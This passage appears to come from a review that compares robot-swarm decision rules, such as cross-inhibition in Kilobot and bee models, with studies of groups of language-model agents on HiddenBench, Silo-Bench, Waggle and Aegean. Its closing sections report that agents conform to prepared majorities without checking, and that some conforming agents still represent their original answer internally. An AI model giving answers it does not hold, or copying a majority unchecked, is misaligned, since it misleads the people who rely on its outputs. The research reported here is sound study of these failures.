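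Zakir and colleagues report that the robots followed the trends in their models and simulations. Small differences appeared near full agreement, probably because some robots got stuck at the walls. The trials don't establish how often cross-inhibition fails. If a swarm chose the worse option one time in five, it would still choose the better one in three trials in a row 51% of the time. Each trial also lasted only 20 minutes. A robot took roughly 100 seconds to explore and up to 40 to broadcast, so it had only about nine chances to switch options.

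The evidence on biases towards the better option comes mainly from simulations of 100 robots over 110 minutes. In one set, the swarm had to find the more common colour, so the better option was also easier to find. With a 52 to 48 mix of tiles, direct switching gave a stable majority only if at most about 5% of updates were asocial, and with a 55 to 45 mix the limit was about 10%. The bias helped little because it pulled support towards 52% or 55% rather than towards agreement, but a strong bias gave direct switching a clear majority.

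Cross-inhibition was also faster in most conditions. Its decision time hardly changed between swarms of 50 and 400, while direct switching slowed as the swarm grew. Larger swarms using cross-inhibition also chose the better option more often, because chance had less effect on which option first took the lead. These results don't account for crowding, which could slow real robots. The average times also leave out runs that never reached a decision, which makes direct switching look faster than it was.

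### More than two options

Direct switching quickly becomes less effective as options are added. Suppose one option has quality 1, the others have quality 0.92, and one update in ten is asocial and equally likely to favour any option. Under the voter equation, 66% of the swarm then favours the best option when there are two options, 51% when there are three and 37% when there are five. Each extra option reduces the share of asocial updates that favour the best one, and the best option's small advantage in broadcasting does not fully make up for this.

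In the team's models and simulations, cross-inhibition was more robust. It produced similar majorities with up to five options as long as fewer than about 15% of updates were asocial. Above that level, the swarm deadlocked sooner when it had more options. This agrees with the analysis of bee swarms, in which independent discovery makes ties among several sites much harder to break.

In one exception to the decline of direct switching, a third option of very low quality slightly increased agreement on the best one. Robots that adopted the poor option hardly broadcast at all, so they behaved rather like uncommitted robots until a neighbour recruited them.

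### When the worse site is easier to find

A swarm can also overcome a misleading bias by relying more on its members' broadcasts. March-Pons and colleagues programmed 35 Kilobots with a version of List and colleagues' bee model, in which λ is the weight each member gives to others' broadcasts and members never inhibit one another. The two sites had qualities of 7 and 10.

In one set of trials, a robot searching alone had a 40% chance of finding the worse site at each step and a 20% chance of finding the better one. The researchers ran five trials for each value of λ. With λ = 0, the worse site usually led. With λ = 0.3, the two sites were equally likely to lead, and from λ = 0.6 the better site usually won clearly. The model's long-run equation gives similar results. Between λ = 0 and λ = 0.9, support for the worse site falls from 48% to 9%, while support for the better site rises from 34%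 to 80%.

The robots used only messages from within 7 centimetres, yet their average results were close to those of a model in which every member receives messages from every other. This is largely because advertising robots carried their opinions around the arena as they moved. In simulations where the robots stood still, the better site had less support at high values of λ. Equations that assume everyone can meet everyone may therefore describe a crowded, mobile swarm reasonably well but a sparse or stationary group poorly.

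This swarm can still deadlock between equal sites without inhibition. March-Pons and colleagues suggest that robots could respond by no longer searching on their own, or by relying entirely on advertisements. But a robot that hears only a few neighbours may not be able to tell that the whole swarm is deadlocked.

### Stability against accuracy

The stability of cross-inhibition is a drawback when a swarm has made the wrong decision. Reina and colleagues simulated swarms in which all the flexible members began by supporting the worse option, and measured how long they took to change. Swarms using the weighted voter model quickly switched to the better option. Swarms using cross-inhibition rarely switched in a reasonable time unless the options differed greatly or many members were stubborn.

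The rules explain the difference. Under direct switching, even a few supporters of the better option convert more robots than they lose, because they broadcast for longer. Under cross-inhibition, nearly every message these few supporters read comes from robots favouring the other option and stops them broadcasting before they can recruit. With qualities of 1 and 0.92 and no asocial updates, the equations have an equilibrium where 31% of robots support the better option, 36% the worse one and 33% neither. If support for the worse option rises slightly from there, that option goes on to win.

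The weighted voter model is therefore the more accurate rule when there are no asocial updates, as long as the better option still has at least one supporter. Zakir and colleagues agree, but argue that its accuracy can be misleading once asocial updates occur. Their simulations counted a decision as correct if support for the better option reached 75% at any point before the time limit. If support hovers around 60%, it may reach 75% by chance and then fall back, and this will happen more often for the better option than for the worse one. The swarm then scores well for accuracy even though it has not settled. A brief majority may be of little use to a swarm that has to move together.

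Reina and colleagues answer the charge of inaccuracy by arguing that the rate at which a group collects rewards is usually a better measure than the share of correct choices. If two options are worth 1 and 0.95, a swarm that picks the worse one 40% of the time still gets 98% of the best possible value, while an undecided swarm may get nothing. The argument is strong for similar options, where cross-inhibition most often leads to the wrong choice. However, Reina and colleagues inferred the advantage from the pattern of choices and did not measure rewards in a task.

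The argument is weaker if a bias can trap the swarm on a much worse option. In the last row of the table for the 50-robot trials, starting with an even split leads to the better option, but an 82% majority for the worse one would also be stable. A swarm that reached that majority by chance would lose about a third of the value.

A moderate number of asocial updates can keep the swarm from getting stuck on the worse option. With a quality ratio of 0.66 and no asocial updates, agreement on either option is stable. If one update in ten is asocial and unbiased, only the majority for the better option remains stable, because the updates keep reintroducing supporters of that option. Both robot studies found this effect. More asocial updates than necessary make the final majority smaller, so the best number depends on how different the options are, which the swarm does not know in advance.

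The better rule also depends on what happens after the decision. Zakir and colleagues suggest direct switching when robots report to a human operator, because the operator can take a long split as a sign that the options are nearly equal. They prefer cross-inhibition for robots that must act alone, such as a swarm choosing which part of a fire to fight first. Attackers who send false messages can prevent a swarm from deciding if it uses direct switching, or lead it to agree on the wrong option if it uses cross-inhibition.

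If the options change over time, permanent agreement becomes a drawback. According to Valentini, designers then favour methods that leave a minority outside the consensus, so that the swarm keeps exploring and can detect a change.

### Members without a preference

Uncommitted robots help cross-inhibition break ties, because a lead grows faster when more of these robots are available. In *Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making*, Colombo, Eyrea Irazú and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about uninformed members, who have no preference. In their model, each member has a heading, and two informed groups want to go in different directions. Everyone settles on a compromise if the two directions are close, but the compromise collapses and the group polarises if they are far apart.

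Uninformed members resist rapid changes of heading without favouring either direction. This damping slows the collapse but does not change the angle at which a compromise stops being possible. If the disagreement widens steadily, the group therefore stays together for some time beyond that angle. The extra angle is proportional to the damping to the power of 2/3, so doubling the damping increases it by about 59%.

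The two results concern different situations. A swarm choosing between red and blue cannot compromise, and its uncommitted members are waiting to be recruited. In the heading model, the group can take a middle course, and uninformed members follow their neighbours but never acquire a preference. Delay is useful if the group can accept the compromise, but not if it must pick one of two nests.

Colombo and colleagues looked for signs of such a delay in earlier data from ten runs with 100 Kilobots and two identical sites. The typical run first reached a 3-to-1 majority among signalling robots at about step 300, and the runs differed most at about step 305. They call the data supportive rather than decisive, but the support may be weaker than that, because runs that decide at different times will always differ most when some have decided and others have not, whatever causes the delay. The robots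 without an opinion could also acquire one later, unlike the model's uninformed members. A better test would vary the number of permanently uninformed robots and measure how the decision time changes.

### Keeping several possibilities open

A robot that becomes uncommitted forgets what it believed. It could instead remember which answers are still possible. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Improves Multi-agent Social Learning* (Liu, Lawry and Crosscombe, 2026) models agents that hold a set of possible answers and look for evidence until only one remains. When two agents meet, they compare their sets. If the sets overlap enough, both agents keep only the shared answers. Otherwise, both keep every answer that either considered possible.

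Suppose one agent thinks the answer is 1 or 4 and another thinks it is 2 or 4. They have one answer in common out of three. Under a precise rule, any overlap is enough to rule out the answers they don't share, so both become certain of 4. Under a moderately imprecise rule, an overlap of a third is too small, so both consider 1, 2 and 4 possible and keep looking for evidence.

This caution can help a group that starts out wrong reach the right answer. In one calculation, 97% of the agents began with the same false answer, and 40% of the evidence on each of two yes-or-no questions was incorrect. The agents agreed on the false answer under the precise rule but on the true one under the moderate rule. A very imprecise rule prevented agreement, even when 97% of the agents had started with the true answer. In simulations of 100 to 400 agents, the moderate rule helped larger groups more.

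Under the moderate rule, as under cross-inhibition, agents that meet disagreement become doubtful, but they then return to the evidence instead of adopting the next opinion they hear. This could make a group less likely to lock in a mistake. Liu and colleagues have not tested the rule with robots. In their model, any agent can meet any other, and there are only four possible answers. Groups in the model were also accurate under most starting conditions if agents gathered evidence often and exchanged beliefs rarely, so a swarm might avoid some early mistakes simply by exploring more between messages.

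## Tests with groups of language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model is a program that repeatedly sends the model instructions, data and incoming messages, then acts on the model's reply. Unlike a Kilobot, which can broadcast its opinion but not its reasons, such an agent can share both. It can also compare many options by itself, so the comparison needs to emerge from interactions within the group mainly when no agent has all the information.

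Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and discussion can amplify them, according to *Consilience* (2026). Many groups of agents have a manager that assigns the work or a coordinator that counts the answers. One program then holds all the group's information, so the group is not leaderless in the way that bee and ant colonies are.

### Agreeing on a name

The identical-options test is easy to adapt to language models. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) used a naming game, in which two agents at a time each pick a name and score points if the names match. An agent sees the choices and payoffs from its own earlier rounds, but not the rest of the population. Populations of agents running Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct came to share one name without central control. The table shows which name won when agents had only two to choose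 from.

| Names | Winner | Runs won |
|---|---|---|
| Q and M | M | 40 of 40 |
| X and Y | X | 40 of 40 |
| Alice and Bob | Alice | 40 of 40 |
| F and J | F | 24 of 40 |

If two names were equivalent, a result at least as uneven as 24 to 16 would occur by chance 27% of the time, so F and J may well be equivalent. A result of 40 to 0 would almost never occur by chance, so either the agents preferred M, X and Alice from the start or interaction consistently favoured those names. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they clearly had an individual preference, because agents with no memory of earlier rounds already favoured A. The population then settled on A.

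A match makes an agent more likely to repeat a name, which is positive feedback. This feedback seems to break the symmetry between F and J, much as a scent trail does on a bridge with equal branches. In the other pairs, it may only have amplified a bias the agents already shared.

### Pooling split information

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested informed choice with 65 tasks called HiddenBench. In one task, four agents must evacuate people to North Hill, East Town or West City. All four know seven facts, which make North Hill look like a poor choice. Each also knows one fact that the others lack:

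- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire has blocked the truck.

Together, these facts rule out both towns. The agents do not know that their information differs. They discuss the options without a manager, and the researchers then score each agent's choice.

Across 15 models, agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1% in groups and about 98% with all the facts. People had the same difficulty on three of the tasks, where discussion raised their accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, still well below the 60.4% they reached with full information.

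Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to generate most of the tasks, and kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed otherwise. This makes the tasks unusually hard for agents that do not share their facts. But the selection did not depend on results after discussion, so it did not guarantee the agents' failure to pool information.

The researchers then changed how agents communicated on 18 of the tasks.

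| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| A "secretary" agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts and doubts, then vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent states all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The last row shows that the agents could reason well from the facts once they had them. Their main problem was failing to mention facts that only one of them knew. The secretary helped, but it also gave the group a central collector of information, which it didn't have before.

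Counting supporters would not solve this problem. A scout bee's support reflects a cavity's overall quality because she inspects the whole cavity. In HiddenBench, every agent's initial support is based mostly on the same misleading facts, so recruitment would amplify the mistake. An inhibitory signal could remove support for the wrong town, but the group would still lack the facts that make North Hill the right choice.

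The exchange of facts and doubts is closer to a useful form of inhibition. In each of two rounds, every agent shares one or two facts and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. The trial did not test these two steps separately, so the improvement could come entirely from sharing facts. Opposition alone was unreliable. When Li and colleagues told one agent in a group of four to dissent, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2% with GPT-4.1 but fell from 88.9% to 30.6% with Gemini-2.5-Flash.

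Discussion seemed to help larger groups less. It raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. But the researchers used different tasks for different group sizes, with only five tasks each for groups of five, six and seven. Groups of six also did better than groups of five.

### When every piece matters

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests much larger groups. It divides the data for 30 computing problems among up to 100 agents, which must all produce the correct answer. The problems range in difficulty from finding the largest number in a list to sorting the whole list. They are closer to shared calculations than to choices between options, but they test whether a group can combine information that no member holds in full.

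Success rates fell as groups grew. With the model DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate dropped from 61.2% for two agents to 18.1% for 100. No group of 50 or more agents solved any of the hardest problems. Splitting the work lowered success even in pairs. With GPT-OSS-120B, pairs solved 41% of the hardest problems, while one agent with all the data solved 80%.

In 37% of the runs that the researchers classified, at least one agent submitted an answer too early. One did so after contacting only 28 of 100 members. A bee swarm can reasonably act on a sample, because a few dozen scouts can give a good indication of a site's quality, but this is much riskier when every piece of information may matter. If a random list is split equally among 100 agents, an agent that has seen 28 of the shares has only a 28% chance of having seen the largest number.

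SILO-BENCH does not appoint a leader, but the agents sometimes created one. When 20 agents had to find the largest number, nearly all of them sent their data to Agent 0, which was efficient for such a simple task. On the hardest problems, the agent collecting the data received more than it could handle, and the group did worse. Numbering the agents may have made it easy for them to agree on which one would collect the data.

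### One local rule for every agent

*Waggle* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does not give its agents the group's size or a list of members. Every agent runs the same small model, Qwen3-4B, with the same training. In each round, the model receives the task, the agent's private data, a suggested next step, messages from neighbours, the agent's current commitment and its remaining budget. In a single reply, it chooses an action, any messages to send and any change of commitment.

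Each message makes a claim and rates it on four scales.

| Part of a message | Range | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0 to 4 | How new the information is |
| Support | 0 to 4 | How strongly the evidence favours the claim |
| Conflict | 0 to 4 | How strongly the evidence contradicts it |
| Lifetime | 1 to 8 | How many more steps the message can last |

An agent that passes on a message cannot raise the message's ratings and must shorten its lifetime by at least one step. A message with a lifetime of three therefore disappears after a few steps unless an agent renews the claim from its own evidence. This limits how far a rumour can spread, much as evaporation limits how long a scent trail lasts.

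The small model learned the rule from a larger model, GPT-4o, so the rule did not emerge from the group. GPT-4o acted as a teacher by choosing responses to 6,912 separate situations, each described from one agent's point of view. Further training taught the small model to respond in the same way when the researchers renamed its neighbours or reordered their messages, and to predict how its local situation would change. While the agents run, fixed software around the model checks messages, deletes expired ones and signals to each agent when it has enough support or data to act.

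In the spatial tasks, this readiness check is a kind of local quorum. It requires messages from at least two neighbours making the same claim, a total support of 8 or more, no conflict and reasonable agreement on direction. Two messages with the maximum support of 4 each are enough. The check does not test whether sources are independent, so both messages could have come from one observation that reached the agent by two routes, and the check could count one agent's mistake twice.

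In SILO-BENCH, the software instead checks whether an agent has enough data to construct an answer. This check is aimed directly at early submission, so part of Waggle's success may come from the check rather than from the learned rule.

### Results on SILO-BENCH

Zou and colleagues ran all 30 problems with groups of 16, 32 and 64 agents. Each agent could communicate with at most three neighbours for nine rounds.

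| System | 16 agents | 32 agents | 64 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 10.7% | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| Simple exchange of messages | 74.7% | 67.0% | 14.3% |
| Fixed hand-written rule | 77.6% | 69.7% | 15.0% |
| Agents trained on GPT-4o's full transcripts | 79.0% | 69.0% | 43.7% |
| Waggle | 86.3% | 79.0% | 58.2% |

With 64 agents, Waggle succeeded 58.2% of the time, compared with about 15% for simple exchange and the fixed rule. The agents trained on transcripts are a stricter comparison because they use the same small model and almost the same number of model calls. Waggle outperformed them by 14.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 20.5).

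In a group of 64, each Waggle agent received only about eight messages, so it could not receive messages from all the others directly, and information had to pass through other agents. This worked less well on the hardest problems, where success fell from 64.5% with 32 agents to 17.1% with 64.

Waggle's advantage also depends on the test. On a separate set of cases with 64 agents, its success rate was 68.2%, with a confidence interval of 65% to 72% that excludes the main result. In groups of four and eight, both simple methods solved every case in a set of six problems, while Waggle solved 97.9% with about 23% fewer messages. When GPT-4o did the private work for groups of 32, both simple methods got perfect scores on one of the hardest problems, and Waggle scored 79.4%. The learned rule seems most useful for large groups of small models that can exchange few messages.

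### What the insect-like signals contribute

For a biologist, the most revealing comparison is with the fixed rule. Zou and colleagues gave it support, inhibition, a quorum, reversible commitments and expiry, which are most of the features of a simple swarm model. On SILO-BENCH with 64 agents, it beat simple exchange by less than one percentage point. On five graph problems that Waggle had not been trained on, the fixed rule solved 55% of cases, compared with 44% for simple exchange and 61% for Waggle. Insect-like signals can therefore help without a learned rule, depending on the task.

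Another experiment kept Waggle's software the same and changed only what made the decisions. It also tested how groups responded when new evidence contradicted a commitment. In one task, agents pursue a target that suddenly moves. A group recovered if it reopened its old commitment because of the new evidence and then formed a new one that the evidence supported.

| Source of decisions | Success on SILO-BENCH, 64 agents | Recovery after late counterevidence |
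|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.6% | 38 of 40 |
| Waggle | 68.2% | 36 of 40 |
| The same small model without training | 39.2% | 23 of 40 |
| Fixed priorities | 27.6% | 14 of 40 |
| Private work only, no messages | 11.2% | 1 of 40 |

Agents in every row but the last had the same ways to support, challenge and revise a claim. The large differences between those rows show that it matters when agents use each signal, not only whether the signals exist. In a larger set of trials, the extra training raised recovery to 88.5%, from 80.0% with training on the teacher's responses alone.

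Zou and colleagues then removed parts of the software. Without a way to handle conflict, no group recovered in 40 trials. The same happened when agents could not reverse a commitment. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the definition of recovery required conflict to reopen a commitment. A group that reached the right answer in another way would not have counted as recovered. A better measure would be how many agents ended with the right answer, whatever made them change.

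The test of message expiry mostly avoids this problem. Groups whose messages never expired recovered in 33 of 40 trials, three fewer than usual, but took about four rounds longer. Expiry seems to help groups change their minds faster, but it does not seem essential.

Support in Waggle partly serves as recruitment, since a message can lead a neighbour to adopt a claim and pass it on. However, the agents have no separate recruiting behaviour, and the researchers labelled certain messages "recruitment" afterwards. Conflict works differently from cross-inhibition in a bee swarm. A scout can stop a bee from dancing for a rival site without knowing anything bad about that site, whereas Waggle's software blocks any challenge that the sender's local evidence does not support. In one set of pursuit trials, it blocked 118 of 170 proposed challenges. A Waggle challenge is therefore more like the stop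 signal of a forager that has just been attacked at a feeder.

Abandonment has no close counterpart because, although messages expire by themselves, an agent gives up a commitment in response to evidence. None of the ablations tests whether conflict can break a tie between two equally good options, as cross-inhibition does in the bee equations.

### Breaking symmetry between copies

Identical agents have difficulty breaking ties. Suppose two agents have the same information and must choose one of themselves as leader. If both run the same model and it always gives the same reply to the same input, both will claim the role or both will decline it. Zou and colleagues proved more generally that a perfectly symmetrical group stays symmetrical unless something random or external distinguishes its members.

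The researchers supplied the necessary randomness by giving each agent a private random number. On a task that required groups to pick a leader, Waggle's score rose from 0.50 to 0.80. Nearly all of the gain came from networks where no agent's position already set it apart.

Agents that exchanged no messages scored 0.88 on a consensus task, not far below Waggle's 0.94, but only 0.05 on the leader task. This is probably because copies of one model tend to give the same answer, which helps only when the agents are supposed to agree.

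### When agreement is stable enough to act on

Agents that communicate may agree briefly and then change their answers. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three agents solving a maths problem. Their first answers are 17, 17 and 13, so 17 has a majority. After the agents read one another's reasoning, their answers become 13, 17 and 13. A system that stopped at the first majority would have returned 17, which is wrong.

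Their protocol, Aegean, works as follows:

1. A leader sends the problem to every agent and collects answers from a majority.
2. It sends these answers and the reasoning behind them to all the agents, which produce new answers.
3. It repeats this exchange until at least α agents give the same answer for β rounds in a row.

With Aegean's usual settings, two of three agents must agree for two rounds. The leader then stops any agents that are still working. Any agent can lead, and if the leader fails, the others elect a replacement. Aegean is still not a leaderless system, because the leader collects and counts the answers.

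On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy was 85% when the group acted on its first agreement and about 98% when the agreement had to last two rounds. Requiring three or four rounds took longer without improving accuracy. In a separate test with five models and olympiad problems, acting on the first answer from any agent gave almost no correct solutions, probably because the fastest models were not the best. Accuracy reached about 43% when three agents had to agree, and requiring four or five did not improve it.

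Aegean was also much faster than a system that waited for every agent and ran for a fixed maximum number of rounds. With commercial models, the average time fell from 49.2 to 8.0 seconds on GSM8K and from 543.6 to 198.8 seconds on olympiad problems. Its accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points lower across the tests.

A stability rule improves accuracy only if wrong majorities break up more often than right ones. Suppose the first majority is right 80% of the time, and right majorities survive another round 95% of the time but wrong ones only 50%. Among the majorities that survive, 0.76/(0.76 + 0.10) = 88% are right. If wrong majorities also survive 95% of the time, because all the agents share the same misconception, accuracy stays at 80%.

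Ruan and colleagues prove that answers never get worse if an agent's new answer is always at least as good as the best one it has read. Their own data contradict this assumption. On 90 problems from the AIME, an American maths competition, DeepSeek-R1 initially solved 70%. A weaker Llama model improved from 3% to 54.4% after reading those answers, but on at least 14 problems it must have read a correct answer and still given a wrong one. The guarantee therefore does not hold for these models, though the measured accuracy is still useful.

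The protocol uses support and a quorum but has no inhibitory signal. Agents can abandon an answer after reading a better argument, which is not the spontaneous abandonment seen in bees. A leaderless version might let each agent apply the stability rule to its neighbours' answers. Different parts of the group could then form stable majorities for different answers, as can happen in robot swarms.

It is also unclear how much working as a group adds. On olympiad problems, Aegean solved 47% and the best single model 18%, but the group used far more computation than one model answering once. In *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the group's performance by that of the best single agent given the same amount of computation. A ratio above 1 would indicate a gain from working together. For Aegean, a fair comparison would give the single model the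 group's average of about 65,000 tokens (pieces of text) per problem and let it make several attempts.

### Agreement without persuasion

Agents may also change their answers simply because others disagree with them. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) placed one agent among six others that gave prepared answers. In one version of the test, Llama3-70B conformed 69.9% of the time when all six agreed and 32.6% when only three did. Qwen2-72B, however, conformed more often when five of the six agreed (39.9%) than when all six did (30.0%). For comparison, *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) gives a rate of about 32% for people facing a unanimous majority in Solomon Asch's experiments.

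Conformity is a form of positive feedback, but an agent that adopts the majority's answer without checking it is like a honeybee scout that dances for a site she has not inspected. Such unchecked copying may be why debate often adds little. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites work by Choi and colleagues, who found no significant difference in accuracy between debate and independent answers when they combined both sets of answers in the same way.

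Some agents that conform seem to keep their original view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used questions that require an intermediate fact, and had each agent answer alone before it saw the majority's view. The researchers then examined the internal activity of agents that conformed. In three of four models, the researchers could still detect the intermediate fact behind the original answer more strongly than an unrelated fact. Strengthening the internal representation of that intermediate fact restored the original answer in two Qwen models, but not in a Gemma model where the fact was about as easy to detect.

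These agents would count towards a quorum even though they still represented the premise of a different answer. A stability rule would not exclude them, because an agent can repeat the majority's answer for as many rounds as the rule requires. One remedy would be to record every agent's answer before discussion and require any agent that changes its answer to cite the evidence for the change.
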